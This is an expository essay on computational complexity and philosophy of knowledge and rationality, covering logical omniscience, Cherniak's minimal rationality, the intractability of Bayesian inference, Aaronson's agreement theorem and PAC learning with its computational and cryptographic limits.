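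Learning remains a difficulty, because an agent who already has every polynomial-time function can't discover a new algorithm. In 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found the first polynomial-time algorithm that provably tests whether any number is prime, but Cobham's agent would have had it all along. Aaronson replies that people may have a "latent ability" without knowing it, because they don't know a suitable algorithm or don't know that a familiar one works. If P = NP, Levin's parallel search would be an extreme case, since it would already solve SAT in polynomial time without anyone knowing it. Aaronson concedes that this calls for a further account of how people know about algorithms, but claims some progress, since a person might fail to factor a large number because no fast method exists.

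### Putting the cost into the logic

Logicians had already considered whether knowledge should depend on which algorithms exist or on which one the agent has. Yoram Moses proposed in 1988 that an agent knows whatever some algorithm in a given class, such as the polynomial-time algorithms, could compute from the agent's information, as a note in *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis* explains. In 1994, Joseph Halpern, Moses and Moshe Vardi introduced *algorithmic knowledge*, which gives each agent a particular algorithm that takes a statement and outputs "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent knows the statement if the output is "Yes". Rohit Parikh had proposed something similar in 1987, basing knowledge on the answers an agent would give to questions.

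Such an agent can know the axioms without knowing the theorems. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* adds the notion of a *sound* algorithm, one whose definite answers are always correct. *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* points out that algorithmic knowledge obeys no interesting logical laws unless one restricts the algorithms. For example, an agent might accept A and accept B but output "?" for "A and B". The paper therefore gives the agent a set of deduction rules with an efficient procedure for applying them.

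Algorithmic knowledge also handles Stalnaker's case poorly. Given the statement "the prime factors of 1591 are 43 and 37", the algorithm only has to multiply the two numbers and check that they are prime before it outputs "Yes". The agent therefore counts as knowing the factors, though the same agent could not name them if asked. This happens because the statement includes the certificate. Aaronson's proposal avoids the problem because it concerns questions whose answers the person must produce.

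Artemov and Kuznets still assume a rational agent, but ask how hard it is to prove what the agent knows. A theory passes their weak test if, whenever a claim of the form "the agent knows F" is true, F has a proof whose length is at most polynomial in the length of that claim. It passes the strong test if an algorithm can also construct the proof from the claim in polynomial time.

Standard logics of knowledge fail both tests, unless some widely believed conjectures are false. In these logics, "the agent knows F" is only one symbol longer than F. Passing the weak test would therefore give every valid propositional formula a short proof, and NP would equal coNP. Passing the strong test would give a fast way to find those proofs, and P would equal NP. The converse also holds for S5, a popular logic in which agents know what they know and what they don't. If P = NP, a program can decide in polynomial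 time which S5 formulas are valid, and another theorem then gives a version of S5 that passes the strong test. So for S5, omniscience about logic is feasible exactly when P = NP.

They turn to *justification logic*, in which a claim to knowledge can include the reasoning behind it. Stating Fermat's Last Theorem, they point out, helped nobody to know that it was true, whereas the proof object that the proof-checking program Coq produced for the four-colour theorem lets another computer verify that theorem. Justification logic gives a good account of knowledge that someone has already acquired, but it is less useful for explaining why one piece of evidence is so much harder to find than another.

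In 2009, Marcello D'Agostino and Luciano Floridi instead measured how deeply a reasoner must nest assumptions made only for the sake of argument. The four conditions from Aaronson's survey together require x, y and z to be equal but neither all true nor all false. None of the conditions gives the value of any variable, so a reasoner who only draws direct consequences can't begin. If the reasoner assumes that x is true, then y and z must be true as well, which the conditions rule out. Assuming that x is false makes all three false, which is also ruled out. One layer of assumption is therefore enough to show the contradiction, while harder formulas need assumptions within assumptions.

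For any fixed depth of nested suppositions, a computer can decide in polynomial time what follows, though the exponent rises with the depth. If one depth were enough for every valid inference, P would equal NP. Each depth describes an agent that is rational and limited. Yet the agent still knows everything that follows within its depth, however many steps a conclusion takes. A direct chain of a million inferences therefore counts as easy, while a short argument with three nested suppositions may be out of reach.

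### Single facts

It is less clear how Aaronson's proposal applies to a single fact. A person who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia remembers it and has no general method for finding capitals. Spektrum's *Faktorisierung von RSA-260* covers a similar case, the factoring of a 260-digit product of two primes, at the time the largest number of its kind that anyone had factored. The people who factored it know its factors but still have no polynomial-time method for factoring the next such number.

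Memory can be treated as a method, since looking up a stored answer is fast. But a question belongs to many families, including one that contains only that question. For the prime factors of 1591, a program that prints "43 and 37" is efficient, and anyone could run it. Aaronson sees part of the problem. He notes that "Is 432,150 composite?" is hard as a question about large numbers in general, but trivial as a question about large numbers ending in 0. He concludes that a person knows the answer if they have a fast algorithm for some family of questions and recognise that this question belongs to it.

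That proposal works for 432,150, where a glance at the last digit is enough, but not for the program that prints "43 and 37". A person who doesn't know the answer doesn't know that this program, among all the programs that print two numbers, is the right one. They could confirm it with a single multiplication if somebody suggested it, but they have to find it first. So the difference between finding and checking reappears inside the definition of "knowing an algorithm", and the proposal assumes some notion of having found one.

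### Where the boundary falls

"A reasonable amount of time" is vague too, like "knows without much thought", and the boundary between polynomial and exponential time doesn't make it precise for one person and one question. Computing perfect play on an ordinary chessboard takes a fixed number of steps, perhaps 10^60, which technically counts as polynomial. There is also no fact about how many of the twelve divisions a person may do before we say they worked out the factors of 1591 rather than knew them.

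But vagueness was only part of the puzzle. Stalnaker's difficulty remains even if we fix the limit at exactly ten seconds, because a person may still answer one question in time and not another, though both answers carry the same information. The proposal explains this difference and predicts which question will be harder as the numbers grow, even though it leaves the boundary vague.

Aaronson thinks complexity theory has not come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience, and he doesn't know whether a satisfying formal account is possible. He compares this to physics, where theorists may understand a phenomenon only in a limiting case, such as gravitational entropy in black holes. Here the limiting case is a family of questions that grow without bound. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has a related doubt about models of belief. A realistic model would not assume that people can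 instantly access all their information, and ideally it would not depend on the details of how the mind stores it. Schwarz suspects that the facts about access may have no simple description that leaves out those details.

### Knowing that a method works

Aaronson treats knowing how to do something as more fundamental than knowing that something is true. Philosophers disagree about how the two are related. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that knowing how to do something is not a matter of knowing truths about it. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that it is. On their view, knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing, of some way of riding, that it is a way for you to do it. If they are right, knowing how to factor numbers is knowing that a certain procedure factors them. That is a mathematical fact, so a logically omniscient agent would know it. Cobham's axioms would then not rule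 out omniscience, because the agent would know all such facts about procedures.

Aaronson's explanation of the 1591 case doesn't require Ryle to be right about everything, only that people's abilities to answer questions are limited in ways that logic doesn't capture. Stanley and Williamson could agree with that. They would still need to explain why people don't know every truth about procedures, which is a problem for any theory of propositional knowledge that includes Hintikka's two principles.

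Getting from an ability back to knowledge of a fact is harder. Artemov and Kuznets describe a child who learns a tic-tac-toe strategy by rote. The child can instantly answer "Where should I play?" in every position and never loses, but has only the teacher's word that the strategy can't lose. So besides an efficient algorithm that gives the right answers, a person needs some reason to believe that it does. Aaronson's criterion for primes already includes such a reason, because the algorithm must *provably* output the right digits, and someone who has the proof knows the fact that the algorithm is correct.

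## Can rationality demand what cannot be computed in time?

An agent who knows every consequence of what it knows is a poor model of a human being, but many philosophers have also treated it as a model of how human beings ought to think. On this traditional view, rational people hold consistent beliefs, accept what follows from them, and respond to new evidence as probability theory prescribes. Nobody manages this, and complexity theory suggests that nobody could. One objection to the traditional view therefore uses the principle that "ought" implies "can":

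1. People ought to do only what they can do.
2. Nobody can keep a large body of beliefs consistent, because checking it for consistency is intractable.
3. So rationality does not require people to keep all their beliefs consistent.

The second premise draws on results about how hard it is to check beliefs for consistency. For propositional beliefs, this problem is SAT, and it gets harder in richer logics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. If people reason about what they and others know, the problem is PSPACE-complete, where PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. If their beliefs use "all" and "some", as in first-order logic, the problem is undecidable, whether or not P = NP.

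### One hundred and thirty-eight beliefs

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak made this objection in a 1984 article, "Computational Complexity and the Universal Acceptance of Logic", and in the book *Minimal Rationality* (1986). A computer that checked one line of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton would check about 2 × 10^41 lines in 20 billion years, Cherniak's figure for the age of the universe. A truth table for 138 independent propositions has 2^138 lines, about 3.5 × 10^41, so the computer would not finish. Everybody has more than 138 beliefs, and a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more propositions.

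But this calculation covers only truth tables, which are about the slowest way to check consistency. If the beliefs form a 3-SAT formula with 138 variables, the 1985 algorithm whose running time grows like 1.618^n needs about 7 × 10^28 steps, and Cherniak's computer would finish in under three days. If no two beliefs share any subject matter, a person can check them one at a time. The real support for the second premise is the conjecture that P ≠ NP, on which Cherniak also relied, because it would rule out every polynomial-time method. But it would rule out only methods that work for every possible set of beliefs, and each person has only one set to check.

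Being consistent is also different from checking for consistency. A person could choose one complete description of the world and believe only what it makes true. These beliefs could never conflict, and testing a sentence against the description would be as easy as checking one assignment in SAT. But someone who learns several things that the description makes false needs a new one that fits everything they have learned, and finding one is SAT again. Consistency alone is therefore easy, but consistency together with respect for the evidence is not, and any sensible account of rationality requires both.

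### Minimal rationality

Cherniak also argued against a stronger claim, that someone must be ideally rational to have any beliefs at all. *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (Cherniak, 1983) describes Smith, who knows that flames ignite gasoline, knows that the match in hand has a flame, and does not want to die. Smith holds the match near a gasoline tank to see whether it is empty. If having beliefs required drawing every useful conclusion from them, Smith could not have held both beliefs at that moment. But Smith acted on each of them before and will do so again, so we would have to suppose that Smith keeps losing and regaining them. Ideal rationality would also take unlimited memory and time, so on this view no human would have any beliefs.

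Cherniak instead requires a believer to make some, but not all, of the useful inferences, and to eliminate some, but not all, of the inconsistencies. Which ones depends on how memory works. People can think about only around six items at once, and only those items can serve as premises. Their other beliefs sit in long-term memory, filed by subject. For at least a decade before Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that molds cause bare spots in bacterial cultures and that a bare spot means the bacteria are not growing. They did not connect the two facts, and Cherniak suggests that they had filed the first under laboratory contamination and the second under theory.

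Filing by subject makes recall fast enough to be useful, but it makes connections between files easy to miss. With larger files, people would miss fewer connections but take longer to search. Cherniak concludes that we should expect more rationality of the beliefs a person is thinking about than of those stored in memory. This also makes sense of people who say, "At least some of my beliefs are false." They are almost certainly right, though adding that belief to the others makes the set inconsistent. Cherniak points out that it would be absurd to say this about a set of two beliefs, but reasonable to say it about everything one believes.

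Smith's case refutes the claim that only ideal reasoners have beliefs, and would do so even if P = NP, because the inference Smith missed takes a single step. Complexity theory gives a reason why better organization and more care would never prevent every such failure. The case lends less support to the argument from "ought" implies "can", because Smith could easily have drawn the conclusion and was irrational not to.

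"Some but not all" may also be too permissive, since an agent could satisfy it while missing any particular inference, however simple. Evnine (2001), in *The Universality of Logic*, argues against Cherniak that every rational creature must have certain logical abilities. No hardness result conflicts with this, because a theory can require every reasoner to infer "A" from "A and B", which takes almost no computation, without requiring anyone to solve SAT.

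### Deciding what to think about

Gilbert Harman's *Change in View* (1986) gives another argument against the traditional standard. It separates logic, which concerns what follows from what, from reasoning, which concerns how to change one's mind. Someone who believes A, and that A implies B, need not conclude B. If B is absurd, the person should probably give up A. Every belief also has infinitely many trivial consequences, and Harman thinks people should avoid cluttering their minds with them. Someone who discovers a contradiction and has no time to resolve it may reasonably leave it and avoid drawing conclusions from it.

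A more modest norm would be to make the inferences that are worth making, but finding out which ones those are also takes effort. Adam Morton (2004), in *Epistemic virtues, metavirtues, and computational complexity*, calls this difficulty the "metaresource catch". One example is a trick for adding 37, 19, 13 and 11 by looking ahead for easy pairs. You add 37 and 13 to get 50, then add 19 and 11 to get 69 and 80. The trick is meant to save effort, but looking for pairs takes effort too, and Morton's adult reasoner finds that adding the figures in order is more accurate and at least as fast.

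Morton argues that judging when to stop reasoning, or which premise to abandon, generally takes more resources than the inferences themselves. There is no quick rule that an intelligent person could follow, so people rely on traits such as caution and stubbornness, which work well in some situations and badly in others. Cherniak had noticed that this leads to a regress, because choosing what to inquire into is itself an inquiry. He answered that natural selection ended the regress by making some inquiries automatic.

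Rejecting the traditional standard of rationality because people cannot meet it relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can". That principle also threatens many moderate norms. For example, people may be unable to follow the norm "do the best you can in the time available", because finding the best use of an hour's thought may take more than an hour.

### Degrees of belief

A Bayesian holds that rational people have degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability, and that they revise them by conditioning on what they learn. Harman objected that this takes too much storage. To be ready for any combination of ten pieces of evidence, a person would need over a thousand probabilities for each proposition of interest. Twenty pieces would require about a million, and thirty about a billion.

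Bayesian networks largely solve the storage problem. A network is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those that directly depend on it, and a small table of probabilities for each variable. With thirty yes-or-no variables and at most three arrows into each, 240 numbers are enough. However, Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities from such a network is NP-hard.

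The proof builds a formula into a network. Each variable of the formula becomes an independent fair coin. Each bracket becomes a node that is true when the coins satisfy that bracket, and a final node is true when all the brackets are. The probability that the final node is true is then the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula. For the four-variable formula from the first section, nine of the 16 assignments work, so the probability is 9/16. A formula is satisfiable exactly when this probability is above zero, so anyone who could calculate it exactly could solve SAT, and could even count the satisfying assignments.

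One can approximate this probability by tossing all the coins repeatedly and recording how often the final node is true. About 18,500 rounds bring the estimate within 0.01 of the right answer 95% of the time, however large the formula is. But Bayesians need probabilities given evidence, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating these is also NP-hard. Suppose the evidence is that the final node is true, and we want the probability that the first coin came up heads. One has to discard every round in which the final node is false, which is nearly all of them if only one assignment in 2^100 satisfies the formula.

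Always answering "one half" when asked for a probability gives an error of at most one half, and unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a smaller error in general. Suppose one could. Let coin flips set the variables of a formula, with heads for true, and let the evidence be that the formula is satisfied. If the method's estimate for heads on the first variable is at least one half, heads must be possible given the evidence. Otherwise, tails must be possible. Fixing each variable in turn this way, and adding each choice to the evidence, would find a satisfying assignment if one exists, so the method would solve SAT.

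Many psychologists model perception, language learning and decision-making as Bayesian inference. Some concede that the exact calculation is intractable but say that the mind approximates it. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, 2011) argues that this doesn't solve the problem. It discusses finding the most probable explanation, which means labelling each of a set of hypotheses true or false so that the combination is as probable as possible given the observations. Doing this exactly is NP-hard. It is also NP-hard to find a combination that is close to the most probable, or one whose probability is at least some fixed q between 0 and 1. Approximate algorithms often run fast and perform well in practice, but the paper argues that they do so only on the inputs for which the problem is tractable, and that a psychologist who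 relies on them should say which inputs those are.

What counts as an approximation also matters. Kwisthout (2015) notes that computer scientists usually mean an answer whose value is within some bound of the best. Suppose the most probable explanation of a patient's symptoms has probability 0.31 and the next has 0.30. The second is nearly optimal in this sense, but it may involve entirely different diseases. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian models of cognition show that we are epistemically rational*, holds that the idea that the mind approximates Bayesian rationality is mistaken on a reasonable understanding of approximation. Levy (2025), in *Approximating Bayes*, considers three interpretations of the idea and finds problems with each.

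Some rivals of Bayesianism also demand computations that are hard. Some philosophers hold that rational beliefs are those that fit together best, and in 1998 Paul Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt made this precise. Their theory takes a set of propositions and weighted constraints between pairs of them. If two propositions support each other, a person satisfies the constraint by accepting both or rejecting both. If they conflict, the person satisfies it by accepting one and rejecting the other. The most coherent view is the division into accepted and rejected propositions that satisfies constraints with the greatest total weight. Twenty propositions allow about a million divisions, and Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that finding the best one is NP-hard.

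Approximation works better here. In 1995, Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a polynomial-time method that achieves, on average, at least 87.8% of the greatest possible weight. Johan Håstad later showed that guaranteeing more than about 94% is NP-hard. So whether approximation helps depends on the problem. Even here, the guarantee covers only weight, and the best division might accept a very different set of propositions.

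### Theories of thinking that people could carry out

Iris van Rooij's *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008) used these results to constrain psychological theories. People perceive, reason and decide with limited brains and in limited time, so a correct theory of what they compute must describe something that can be computed with those resources. Van Rooij thought it too strict to equate this with polynomial time, because some NP-hard problems have algorithms whose running time is exponential only in some feature of the input, and these are fast when that feature is small. If an algorithm takes 2^k × n steps, where k is the size of that feature and n is the length of the input, an input of length 10,000 takes about ten million steps when k is 10, whereas 2^n steps would be infeasible.

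Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010) argue in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* that psychologists can't save an intractable theory of what people compute by saying that people use rules of thumb. They recommend revising the theory instead, because a rule of thumb that gives different answers from the theorized function can't explain how people compute that function. Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues examined the available readings of the claim that people only behave *as if* they were making the optimal calculation, and concluded that none avoids the need for tractability.

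The thesis alone does not tell us what people ought to do. It applies in psychology because people have the capacities that the theory describes. But people often violate norms, and they may always violate an intractable one. To derive a limit on norms from the thesis, we again need the principle that "ought" implies "can".

One way to deal with hardness, other than lowering the standard of rationality, is to look at the structure of the questions people face. If all of a person's beliefs are simple facts or rules of the form "if A and B, then C", a computer can check them for consistency in polynomial time. Kwisthout and colleagues point out that finding the most probable explanation is tractable in networks of bounded tree width, a measure of how tangled the connections are. In a tree, only one route joins any two variables, and a computer can update all the probabilities by passing messages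 once in each direction along every link. *Formalization, Complexity, and Adaptive Rationality* argues that many problems people face in normal environments are tractable for similar reasons. A person facing such problems can meet the exact Bayesian standard, but only if the world has the right structure. Someone who assumes a simple network because it is easy to use, when the real dependencies are tangled, will calculate quickly but get wrong answers.

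The other way is to replace the norm. Hoek's *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* (2024) treats beliefs as answers to questions. Someone who believes that it is cold and raining has answered the question of what the weather is like, and so must also believe that it is cold, which answers part of that question. They need not believe that either it is cold or 1591 is prime, though this follows too, because it brings in a different question. Minimally rational people must also avoid blatant inconsistencies, but not all inconsistencies. Hoek's requirement selects the consequences that matter by their subject, so missing the others is not a failure that has to be excused.

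### Ideals that nobody can reach

Defenders of the traditional standard can also reject the first premise. David Christensen's *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004) defends the laws of probability as an ideal for degrees of belief while accepting that no one can fully satisfy them. We often evaluate people by standards they can't meet. Someone with a paranoid delusion may be unable to give it up, but the belief is still irrational. Julia Staffel's *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) argues that getting closer to an unreachable ideal is worthwhile because some ways of becoming less incoherent make people's degrees of belief more accurate and leave them less open to bets they are certain to lose.

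Hardness also affects this defence, because a critic has to apply the standard. Someone who is completely certain of every sentence in a list obeys the laws of probability only if the sentences can all be true together, so deciding whether a person meets the ideal is NP-hard. And if NP ≠ coNP, some inconsistent sets of beliefs have no short proof of their inconsistency, so people could fall short of the ideal without anyone ever being able to show them why.

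A defender of consistency as a requirement of rationality can compare it with truth. A belief can be false even if nobody will ever find out, and few people conclude that truth is the wrong aim. The comparison works well if "rational", like "true", describes a condition that beliefs either meet or fail to meet. It is less convincing if "rational" is more like "careful", which we use to praise and blame people for how they think, because nobody is careless for failing to solve SAT. Much of the dispute seems to come from using "rational" in both senses. Complexity theory gives a reason to separate them, since computational hardness limits what we can blame people for but doesn't change which beliefs are consistent.

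Another question is whether real reasoners come close to the ideal. Hooker (1994), in *Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality*, examines Cherniak's arguments by distinguishing reversible idealisations, which only simplify quantities, from irreversible ones. Ignoring friction in physics is reversible, because one can put the friction back and make it as small as one likes. Assuming unlimited computing power is probably not reversible in this way, since even a huge increase in speed lets a computer that uses truth tables handle only a few more propositions.

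### Agreeing in a reasonable time

So far hardness has counted against ideal rationality, but one well-known result points the other way. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that rational agents with a common prior, meaning that they assigned the same probabilities to everything before they had any evidence, cannot "agree to disagree". If their current estimates are common knowledge (each knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on), the estimates must be equal, even if the agents have seen entirely different evidence. To reach this point, Alice announces an estimate, Bob revises his own and announces it, Alice revises hers, and so on until they agree.

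Real people rarely behave like Aumann's agents. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will build a useful quantum computer by 2050, and Alice thinks it is 90%. If they were such agents, then after announcing her estimate Alice should expect Bob's new one to be, on average, 90%. In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), Aaronson considered whether complexity could explain why real people differ from these agents, either because the conversation would take too long or because nobody could do the calculations. He initially conjectured that the length of the conversation was the reason, but then proved otherwise.

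Suppose Alice and Bob share a prior and want their estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1 to agree within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ over that prior. Aaronson proved that they need at most 1/(δε²) messages. For example, they need at most 64 messages to agree within 1/4 with probability 3/4. This bound does not depend on how much Alice and Bob know.

The proof tracks the average square of Alice's and Bob's estimates over all the situations they might be in. New information spreads estimates out, which raises this average. Someone who is sure to estimate 1/2 has an average square of 1/4. Once they learn the answer, they are equally likely to say 0 or 1, so the average square rises to 1/2. As long as Alice and Bob still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the average by more than δε². The average can never exceed 1, so the disagreement must end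 within 1/(δε²) messages. Two-bit messages meaning "high", "medium" or "low" are also enough, with a larger constant in the bound.

This takes little communication because Alice and Bob only have to agree with each other. If they had to calculate a typical function of everything they know, even roughly, the number of bits would grow in proportion to their knowledge. They also don't have to be right. If their common prior is badly wrong about the world, the theorem does not guarantee that they will agree in their actual situation.

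Alice and Bob still have to work out what to say. Aaronson assumed that each can calculate the quantity in any fully described situation, and can randomly sample situations compatible with either person's initial evidence. Alice and Bob each imagine situations the other could be in, then situations the other could be imagining, and so on, and add a little noise to their messages so that small errors do no harm. An observer with unlimited computing power could then barely distinguish their conversation from one between perfect Bayesians. The number of samples doesn't depend on how much they know either, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). If ε and δ are both 1/2, the bound is more than 2^36864 steps of sampling and evaluation, far more than Cherniak's 2^138. Aaronson admitted that this was impractical, but expected better methods to reduce it, as has often happened after the first polynomial-time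 algorithm for a problem was found.

The more serious limitation of Aaronson's result is its assumption about sampling. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) describes the result as a reduction from reaching agreement to calculating what one should believe given one's evidence, and notes that this calculation may be hard. Dagum and Luby had already shown that in general it is. Aaronson's theorem therefore assumes, without showing, that Alice and Bob can each be good Bayesians alone, and proves that agreeing then takes a number of further steps that does not grow with their knowledge. The 2024 paper replaces perfect Bayesian reasoning with calibration conditions, which require, roughly, that events to which a person gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. These conditions are tractable, and people can meet them without having a prior.

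Agreement also takes more communication when people have to agree on what to do. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026), two agents take turns naming the action they expect to be best, and a third person then acts. The two agents can exchange arbitrarily many bits, even in games where another way of communicating would need only a few.

Aaronson took the theorem to show that the assumption of a common prior is at fault. Sunday school, for example, to some extent gives five-year-olds their priors over possible religions, rather than evidence with which to update a shared one. Nothing in physics, evolution or neuroscience predicts that people would start with the same prior. Different priors are a plausible explanation of much disagreement. But the theorem rules out complexity as an alternative explanation only for people who can already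 work out what their own evidence supports. Two honest people with the same prior and the same evidence could still disagree if each had worked out only part of what followed from it.

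## Does computational hardness limit learning from evidence?

Working out what evidence supports includes finding the general rule behind it. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that past cases give us no logical grounds for conclusions about future ones. In Aaronson's example, someone has seen 500 ravens, all black, and expects the next one to be black too. A green one is logically possible, and it would be circular to reply that the future has always resembled the past. Many people would answer with Occam's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be right. But in 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that simplicity depends on vocabulary. Suppose "grue" means green before 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards, and "bleen" means the reverse. Every emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". The grue hypothesis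 looks needlessly complicated to us, but someone who had only the words "grue" and "bleen" would have to express ours as "all emeralds are grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards".

In 1984, Leslie Valiant proposed a mathematical model of learning from examples, known as *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. It gives conditions under which a limited number of examples is enough to predict new cases, and it separates the number of examples a learner needs from the computation needed to use them.

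### How many examples are enough

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will default on a loan. It describes each applicant by n yes-or-no features, and some unknown rule f determines who defaults. The bank looks at m past applicants and their outcomes and then chooses a hypothesis h, which it will use to predict the rest. The model makes two assumptions:

- A single probability distribution D generates all the applicants, past and future, independently of one another. The bank need not know what D is.
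- The rule f belongs to a set H of hypotheses that the bank chose in advance.

The bank sets an error rate ε and a failure probability δ. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its hypothesis agrees with f on at least a fraction 1 − ε of the cases that D generates. It needs ε because the examples may not include a rare kind of applicant, and δ because the examples may, by chance, be very unrepresentative.

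The number of examples needed follows from a short calculation. Call a hypothesis bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad hypothesis agrees with f on one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, so it agrees on all m examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, where |H| is the number of hypotheses in H. The probability that any of them fits all the examples is therefore less than |H| × e^(−εm). This is at most δ if

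m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With that many examples, the bank can be confident in any hypothesis from H that fits them all. Take 2^100 hypotheses, with ε and δ both 0.01. The formula gives 100 × (69.3 + 4.6), or about 7,400 examples. A hypothesis that is wrong 1% of the time has a chance of only about 5 × 10^−33 of fitting all 7,400, so the chance that any of 2^100 such hypotheses fits them all is less than 1%. Squaring the number of hypotheses, to 2^200, raises the number of examples needed to only about 14,300. Reducing the failure probability to one in a billion raises it from 7,400 to about 9,000. Reducing the error rate has a larger effect, since a rate ten times smaller takes ten times as many examples.

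The number of examples required grows with the logarithm of |H|, which is proportional to the number of bits needed to single out one hypothesis. Aaronson sees this as a form of Occam's razor, because a learner can succeed with a reasonable number of examples only if each hypothesis has a short description. If H contains too many hypotheses, some will fit by luck. With 20 features there are about a million possible kinds of applicant and 2^1,048,576 possible rules. If the bank considers all the rules, the formula gives about 73 million examples, far more than there are kinds of applicant. For any kind the bank has not yet seen, exactly half of the rules that fit its data predict a default, so the bank is in the situation Hume described.

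Scientific hypotheses often contain continuous quantities, so there are infinitely many of them and the formula does not apply directly. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a measure that works for such cases, now known as the VC dimension. It is the largest number of points on which the hypotheses can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. For example, rules of the form "yes if the number lies between a and b" can produce all four patterns on two points, but on three points none of them can produce yes, no, yes. Their VC dimension is therefore two, although there are infinitely many of them. Anselm Blumer and colleagues proved a bound like the one above in which the VC dimension replaces ln|H|. If the VC dimension is infinite, no fixed number of examples is enough for every distribution.

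### Finding a rule that fits

The bound applies to any hypothesis that fits the examples, but it doesn't provide a way to find one. Testing 2^100 hypotheses one at a time is as infeasible as trying every assignment to a formula with 100 variables. A learner with 7,400 examples may therefore have enough evidence and still be unable to find a hypothesis that fits them.

Finding a hypothesis that fits is usually an NP search, like the search for a compact theory of existing data. Pitt and Valiant point out in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (1988) that P = NP would therefore make most reasonable kinds of rule learnable. They also proved that finding a three-term DNF (disjunctive normal form) rule that fits a given set of examples is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP. Such a rule joins three alternatives with "or", and each alternative is one or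 more conditions joined by "and". For example, a bank might lend to anyone who has a job and owns a house, or has savings and no debts, or has a guarantor.

The proof can use map colouring again. Give each country on the map a yes-or-no feature, and build the examples as follows:

- For each country, a case in which that country's feature is off and all the others are on. The rule must accept this case.
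- For each border, a case in which the features of the two neighbours are off and all the others are on. The rule must reject this case.

A map with ten countries and twenty borders gives 30 examples, one for each country and one for each border. If the map has a proper colouring in red, green and blue, a three-term rule fits them all. The red term requires the feature of every country that is not red to be on, and the green and blue terms work the same way. A country's example has only that country's feature off, so the term for its colour accepts it. A border's example has the features of two neighbours off, and every term rejects it because at least one of the two is not that term's colour.

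Conversely, any three-term rule that fits the examples gives a colouring. Each term is assigned its own colour, and each country gets the colour of the first term that accepts its case. If two neighbours got the same colour, one term would accept both the case with only the first country's feature off and the case with only the second's off, so it could not depend on either feature. It would therefore also accept the case with both off, which the rule has to reject.

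Suppose a fast learner for three-term rules exists. We can give it these 30 examples with equal probability and ask for an error rate below 1/30. A hypothesis that accurate must be right on all 30, so the learner would colour the map. To rule out such a learner, Pitt and Valiant assume that NP-complete problems have no fast randomised algorithm. This is slightly stronger than assuming P ≠ NP, and they need it because learners may use randomness. The learner can see every example as often as it likes, so the obstacle is computation rather than a lack of evidence.

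However, the same concepts become learnable if the hypothesis can take a different form. Multiplying out "(a and b) or (c and d) or (e and f)" gives eight brackets joined by "and", beginning with "(a or c or e) and (a or c or f)". Any three-term rule can be rewritten as a list of brackets with at most three entries each. A learner can write down every possible bracket and delete each one that a positive example violates. With 100 features, there are about 1.3 million possible brackets.

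This does not give a fast way to colour maps, because the rule "for every border, at least one of the two neighbours' features is on" fits the examples for every map, including maps that cannot be coloured with three colours. The learner can therefore find this rule without learning anything about colourings.

The new form needs more evidence. With 100 features, the sample bound is about 33,000 examples for a learner that considers only three-term rules and about 91 million for one that considers every list of short brackets. Testing every bracket against all 91 million examples would take about 10^14 checks, or two minutes at a trillion a second, so in this case extra evidence makes up for a shortage of computation.

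Pitt and Valiant proved similar results for other kinds of rule, including rules of the form "it is an elephant if it has at least five of these twelve features", where the learner must find both the features and the number. Rules of thumb can also be hard to find. Even when some DNF rule fits the data and a single "and" condition accepts half of the positive examples and almost none of the negative ones, finding such a condition may be intractable. All these proofs construct special distributions of examples, so the distributions that people meet in practice may be easier to learn from.

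Some learning problems are hard only when the answer must take a particular form. This kind of hardness matters more for understanding than for prediction. For example, a doctor who wants a short list of diagnostic criteria may be unable to find one, even though a computer can predict the diagnosis from the same data.

### Rules that no fast learner can find

If modern cryptography is secure, some rules are unlearnable whatever form the learner's hypothesis takes. Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994), explain why by treating an eavesdropper as a learner. Alice publishes a method for encoding messages and keeps the decoding key secret. Suppose her method is to cube a number and take the remainder after dividing by 33. Bob encodes 4 as 31, because 4³ = 64 = 33 + 31. Alice recovers the 4 by raising 31 to the seventh power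 and again taking the remainder. Eve, the eavesdropper, doesn't know to use the seventh power, but she can encode as many numbers as she likes, and each one gives her an example of decoding: 31 stands for 4, 26 for 5, and 8 for 2.

Real systems such as RSA replace 33 with a number of about 600 digits. Alice's decoding rule is still short because it contains only one secret exponent. There are at most about 2^2048 possible exponents, so by the sample bound about 142,000 examples are enough for ε = δ = 0.01. Eve's computer can generate those quickly. But if any polynomial-time method could turn them into a decoding rule, in any form, Eve could read Alice's messages.

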